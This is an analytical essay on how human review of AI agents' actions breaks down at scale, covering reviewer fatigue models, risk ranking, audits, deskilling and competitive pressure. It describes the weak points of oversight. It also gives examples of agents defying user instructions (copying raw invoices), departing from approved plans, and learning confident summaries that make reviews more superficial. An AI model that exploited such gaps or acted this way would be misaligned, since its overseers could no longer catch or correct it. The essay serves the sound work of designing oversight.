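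Thirty seconds per decision is a realistic assumption. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge an AI agent's requests on one of four approval screens. The median decision took 16 to 39 seconds, depending on the screen. At those speeds, 2,000 requests would take about 9 to 22 hours.

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) uses G for the rate at which decisions need approval and H for the rate at which a person can properly check them. If G is larger than H, either the work is delayed or the reviews get worse. If one reviewer can check 960 requests a day and 2,000 arrive, 1,040 are left over each day, and after a five-day week the backlog alone would take more than another week to clear. Few organizations would accept that delay, so reviews would more likely get shorter until approval is a formality.

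Waiting times grow well before a reviewer is fully busy. If requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from request to answer as the average review time divided by the share of time the reviewer is free. With 30-second reviews, the average is one minute when the reviewer is busy half the time, five minutes at 90% and 25 minutes at 98%. An organization that wants prompt, unhurried reviews therefore has to pay reviewers for some idle time.

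*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) suggests asking whether a safeguard changes how fast the reviewing load grows or only its current level. Escalating 2% of actions divides the load by 50, but if the number of actions doubles every six months, the load will return to its original level in under three years. Hiring a second reviewer would delay this by only six months. This is less of a problem for a hospital that uses AI to help diagnose patients, because its caseload depends on the number of patients. A software company can run a thousand copies of a coding agent at once, so it can keep the human workload constant only by showing people an ever smaller share of the actions.

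### A reviewer who gets tired

Asking people to review more actions can also make each review worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modeled this with a simulated reviewer whose reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

Reliability is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action. The reviewer's capacity, C, is the number of reviews before fatigue sets in, and r_min is the minimum reliability. With C = 25 and r_min = 0.2, the reviewer stops every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, and then reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review. It is 60% after 45 reviews and reaches its minimum of 20% after 65.

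Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying software. A mixture of fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. The system automatically allowed actions below a threshold and sent the rest to the simulated reviewer. A dangerous action could get through if its score was too low or the reviewer was too tired. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second.

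| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, the reviewer does better overall by seeing fewer actions. This follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody has fitted the curve to real people. Turan also labeled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should not run at all. Dangerous actions are much rarer in ordinary use, so 64% is a poor guide to a company's own threshold. The labels themselves are debatable. When Turan had a language model play three different reviewers, the pragmatic one labeled 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one only 45.

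The formula also implies remedies that Turan did not simulate. If a reviewer with a capacity of 25 saw all 83 dangerous actions first, the miss rate would be about 36%, even if the system escalated everything. That is lower than the 42% from escalating less, but it requires a perfect ranking. Five reviewers who each handled 25 actions would miss nothing, but this is because the model assumes that a fresh reviewer is infallible. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, so rest would help real reviewers much less than the formula implies.

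Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume a different curve, in which people need to warm up. In one version, accuracy starts at 80%, soon peaks at 95% and later falls toward 50%. Their system assigns each case to a person or an AI based on its difficulty and how many cases the person has already done. It was more accurate than methods that ignore fatigue, but the people were again simulated, and the tasks were labeling images.

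In Turan's model, someone who reviews only a few requests a day is at their best, while in Zhang's that person may never warm up. An organization could test which model is closer to the truth by planting dangerous requests at random points in its reviewers' working days.

### Ranking actions by risk

The usual way to save reviewers' attention is to escalate only the riskiest actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft argued in a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. The overall catch rate is then the share of harmful actions that the system escalates multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer stops. If the system escalates 80% of harmful actions, a reviewer who stops 70% of those catches 56% of the total, and a perfect reviewer would catch 80%.

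Ranking may also help reviewers catch more of the harmful actions they see. If 2 of 2,000 actions are harmful and ranking puts both among the 40 that a person reviews, harmful actions make up 5% of the queue instead of 0.1%. People miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common, as the luggage experiments showed.

The weak point is the ranking. In Turan's tests, the system could catch every dangerous action only by escalating almost everything. Hossain and colleagues' monitoring program, which traces where an agent's files came from, detected 107 of 120 points at which an action would break the user's rules. If a company used it to choose what people review, reviewers would never see the other 13.

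An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, presumably because the second was better at identifying its own likely mistakes. At 2,000 tasks a day and 30 seconds per review, the difference is 1.6 hours of work a day. Buyers should therefore compare how much review systems need to reach the required reliability, as well as how accurate they are.

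### Approving plans, budgets and rules

A person can also approve a whole plan, which may cover a hundred steps. This assumes that the plan mentions any dangerous step and that the agent will follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, which is risky when the agent can change course after approval.

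A budget lets a person authorize an agent's work without predicting each step. For example, a manager could let an agent spend up to $500 a day and check its purchases weekly. If a separate program enforces the limit, the agent can waste at most $3,500 between checks. Budgets work for anything a program can count, such as money or deleted files, but they work badly for harms that have no natural unit. A limit on the number of emails, for instance, would count an email that leaks a client list the same as any other.

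In the experiment where people supervised an assistant for a simulated day, Yan found that standing rules, such as "never delete anything", reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11. But people did not reliably spend less time in total, because they also had to write the rules.

Reviewing larger units of work for approval can reveal dangers that are invisible in a single step. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and asks to send it to the auditor. The request looks fine because the user has approved the auditor and the file has an ordinary name. The reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

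In one experiment, half of the requests broke the user's instructions. People approved 55% of these when they saw a short description of the action, and 32.5% when they also had the exact details, the original instructions and a full log. Another screen had the same facts as the log but summed up the combined effect in a short statement, such as that the attachment came from raw invoices. With this screen, people approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests, though the improvement over the log could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people did no better with the summary than with the log.

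The summary gave reviewers better information but took longer to read. The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the summary and 16.3 seconds with the short description. At those speeds, a reviewer could handle about 108 requests an hour with the summary and 220 with the short description. If half of the requests were unsafe, as in the experiment, the reviewer would stop about 41 unsafe actions an hour with the summary and 50 with the short description.

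Quick, shallow reviews could therefore do slightly more good than careful ones if unreviewed actions go ahead anyway. At an approval gate, however, unreviewed actions do no harm because they wait, and the hurried reviewer approves about 61 unsafe actions an hour while the careful reviewer approves 13. An organization with too few reviewers should generally make agents wait rather than shorten reviews.

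### Random audits and delays

Random audits don't depend on a ranking. If reviewers check a random 2% of actions and recognize 70% of the harmful ones they see, the chance of catching any particular harmful action is 1.4%, so audits are nearly useless against a single disaster. But if the same fault causes 100 harmful actions, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76%. Audits are therefore useful for finding repeated faults, provided that the organization can still repair the damage.

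A company with time for 40 reviews a day could also test the ranking by spending 10 of them on a random sample of the actions the system would otherwise let through, and the other 30 on the riskiest actions. The test would be slow. Even if the reviewer could recognize every harmful action and found none in 2,500 sampled actions, about a year's work, the system could still be letting through two harmful actions a day.

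A delay on irreversible actions gives people time to notice a mistake. For example, an agent's request to delete a database could wait 24 hours while the system notifies the database's owner. Ideally, the request expires if nobody answers. Someone still has to review the request, so the delay mainly helps by letting the right person do it when rested. Delays are suitable only when waiting is safe, which is usually true of deleting backups but not of ordering a drug for a patient in intensive care.

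Organizations also need a plan for when requests exceed reviewers' capacity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing the system down when requests exceed it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes responding to a flood of requests by either narrowing what the agent may do or requiring a second approver. Narrowing the agent's permissions makes sense because it should reduce the number of requests, but requiring a second approver doubles the work when there are already too few people to do it.

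### AI help for reviewers

An AI assistant could summarize an agent's work and point the reviewer to likely problems. This assumes that the assistant notices what matters and that people keep checking its claims, neither of which is certain. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they read a long record of an agent's steps with summaries in between. According to Hossain and colleagues, the researchers then tried a new interface that helped people find errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong.

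*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes how 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. An assistant might help more by proposing a test for a particular fault than by giving its opinion of the code.

*READY or Not* (2026) cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. If an AI is the better reviewer, adding a person who sometimes follows it and sometimes overrules it could reduce the number of errors caught.

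*Flow-by-Flow* raises the further objection that somebody has to verify an AI verifier too. AI assistance can still be useful, because testing one assistant on a few thousand known cases takes much less time than reviewing every action, but the testing has to continue as the agents change.

### How reviewers lose their skills

The models so far assume that a reviewer starts each day equally capable. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this may not hold over the years. It discusses industrial plants where computers ran the process and operators took over if something went wrong. Operators lose skill when they stop controlling the plant by hand, but they need more skill than average when they take over, because something unusual has usually happened.

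The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a process manually sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone responding to a sudden alarm has no time for that. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

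Bainbridge argued that a company often installs a computer because it decides faster and considers more factors than a person, so the person monitoring it can't check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. If the company chose the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, she wrote, that person has "an impossible task".

This is a little too pessimistic about vetoes. A reviewer who cannot reproduce a decision may still see that it is unacceptable, just as a patient can refuse surgery on the wrong leg. Refusing an action also takes less skill than taking over control of a chemical plant. But recognizing a subtle error requires knowledge of the work, and Bainbridge worried that early automated systems relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

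Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this worse because "oversight degrades the overseer". Users who delegate their work get less practice at weighing evidence and noticing anomalies, which are skills they need to review an agent. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, tired users could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and agents that learn to write them could make later reviews even more superficial.

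Much of the cited evidence, including brain measurements of essay writers and developers' accounts of their own boredom, concerns people who use AI to do their work rather than people who review its output. In code review, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that reviewers approved agent-written code more often as they gained experience, with no such trend for human-written code. The reviewers may simply have learned that the agents were reliable.

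Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced AI that spots growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't a controlled experiment, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Still, it suggests that experienced professionals can lose part of a skill quickly.

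One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users only have to judge a search result, but with an agent they have to authorize actions and follow a plan as it unfolds. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't prove that people won't learn. Long-term evidence will take years to collect, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the research on human oversight it draws on predates long-running agents.

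The obvious remedy is practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly recommends reserving some decisions for people. In a benefits office with 200 files a day, if caseworkers decided 5% of them without the software, at 20 minutes a file, the work would take about 3.3 hours a day. This is much slower than glancing at the software's answers, but it would also show how often the caseworkers and the software disagree.

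Mitchell and colleagues add breaks, rotation between assisted and unassisted work, and planted errors. Bainbridge objected to a measure similar to planting errors. She thought it would be a mistake to make the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An organization can reduce this problem by telling reviewers afterward which errors it planted.

### Competition and the cost of a veto

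Giving human reviewers practice and enough time costs money, and a company's rivals may do without both. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of economies and governments even if no AI system tries to seize power. It argues that companies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can do that work better, a company that insists on strict human oversight will lose ground to competitors that don't, and governments will face the same pressure from other governments. Each decision to remove people may be sensible on its own, but together these decisions could leave humans with very little influence.

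Competitive pressure to remove human vetoes depends on how much a review costs compared with what the decision earns. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, a 30-second review costs 33 cents, which is more than a business earning 10 cents per action can afford. On a mortgage that earns a bank $3,000, even a 20-minute review costs only about $13. The pressure is therefore greatest where decisions are numerous and each earns little, or where a delay of seconds matters, as in financial trading.

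Companies may also keep the veto and cut the time spent on it, as Cigna reportedly did. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) links competitive pressure to shorter timelines for ethical review in four case studies. Four cases can't show how common this is, but one would expect it when a law requires a signature and companies compete on speed.

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) calls the erosion of human oversight in companies "just a matter of time", arguing that machines will eventually be better at monitoring too. That follows only if oversight exists solely to catch errors, and not also to let someone refuse an illegal order.

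Common rules are the natural answer to competitive pressure. If every health insurer in a state has to pay doctors to review refusals, none loses business to a cheaper rival by doing so. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that coordination should not be very hard because governments can regulate companies and only a few companies and states lead in AI. It adds that these companies and states deal with each other repeatedly, so each has a reason to keep its promises.

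Kulveit and colleagues accept that rules requiring human oversight could help, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it, and countries that give up the economic benefits of AI may fall behind those that don't. Shared rules seem most promising for services that can't move abroad, such as hospitals and housing. They seem much less promising for armies, because no country can see whether a rival's officers read a target's file before approving the target.

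*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes that a country gains anything by abandoning oversight. It examines whether a lead in AI lasts, whether regulation slows innovation and whether deregulation improves security, and concludes that sacrificing oversight for speed harms national security. If this is right, countries have less to lose from common rules than they fear. But the paper is about safety regulation in general, and requiring a person to approve each action does slow an AI system down.

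Public resistance could also preserve vetoes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People who see AI taking decisions away from them may organize, and the conflict could redirect or reverse the trend. Such resistance is plausible, but it might not succeed. Strikes, for example, lose much of their force once an employer no longer needs the strikers.

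*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. If an AI system shares people's goals and is more competent than they are, a human veto will often make decisions worse. But as long as nobody can reliably check whether a system shares those goals, a veto over the most dangerous actions gives up little and protects people if it doesn't.

The other main response to competitive pressure is to limit vetoes to a few high-stakes actions. If a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and only five are serious enough to need approval, a reviewer can spend ten minutes on each and finish in less than an hour. The company could afford a second reviewer and would lose little to a competitor that had no reviewers. Reviewers would need regular practice, since they would get little experience from five requests a day.

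This approach is much better at preventing sudden disasters than at preventing the gradual loss of influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. An AI system that sets the terms of thousands of small loans could change who prospers in a city without making a single high-stakes decision. People could keep some control by approving the lending policy and regularly reviewing its results. Companies may also define "high-stakes" too narrowly, or split a $10 million transfer into a thousand payments of $10,000. A rule can prevent such splitting by applying the limit to the total that an agent sends in a day.
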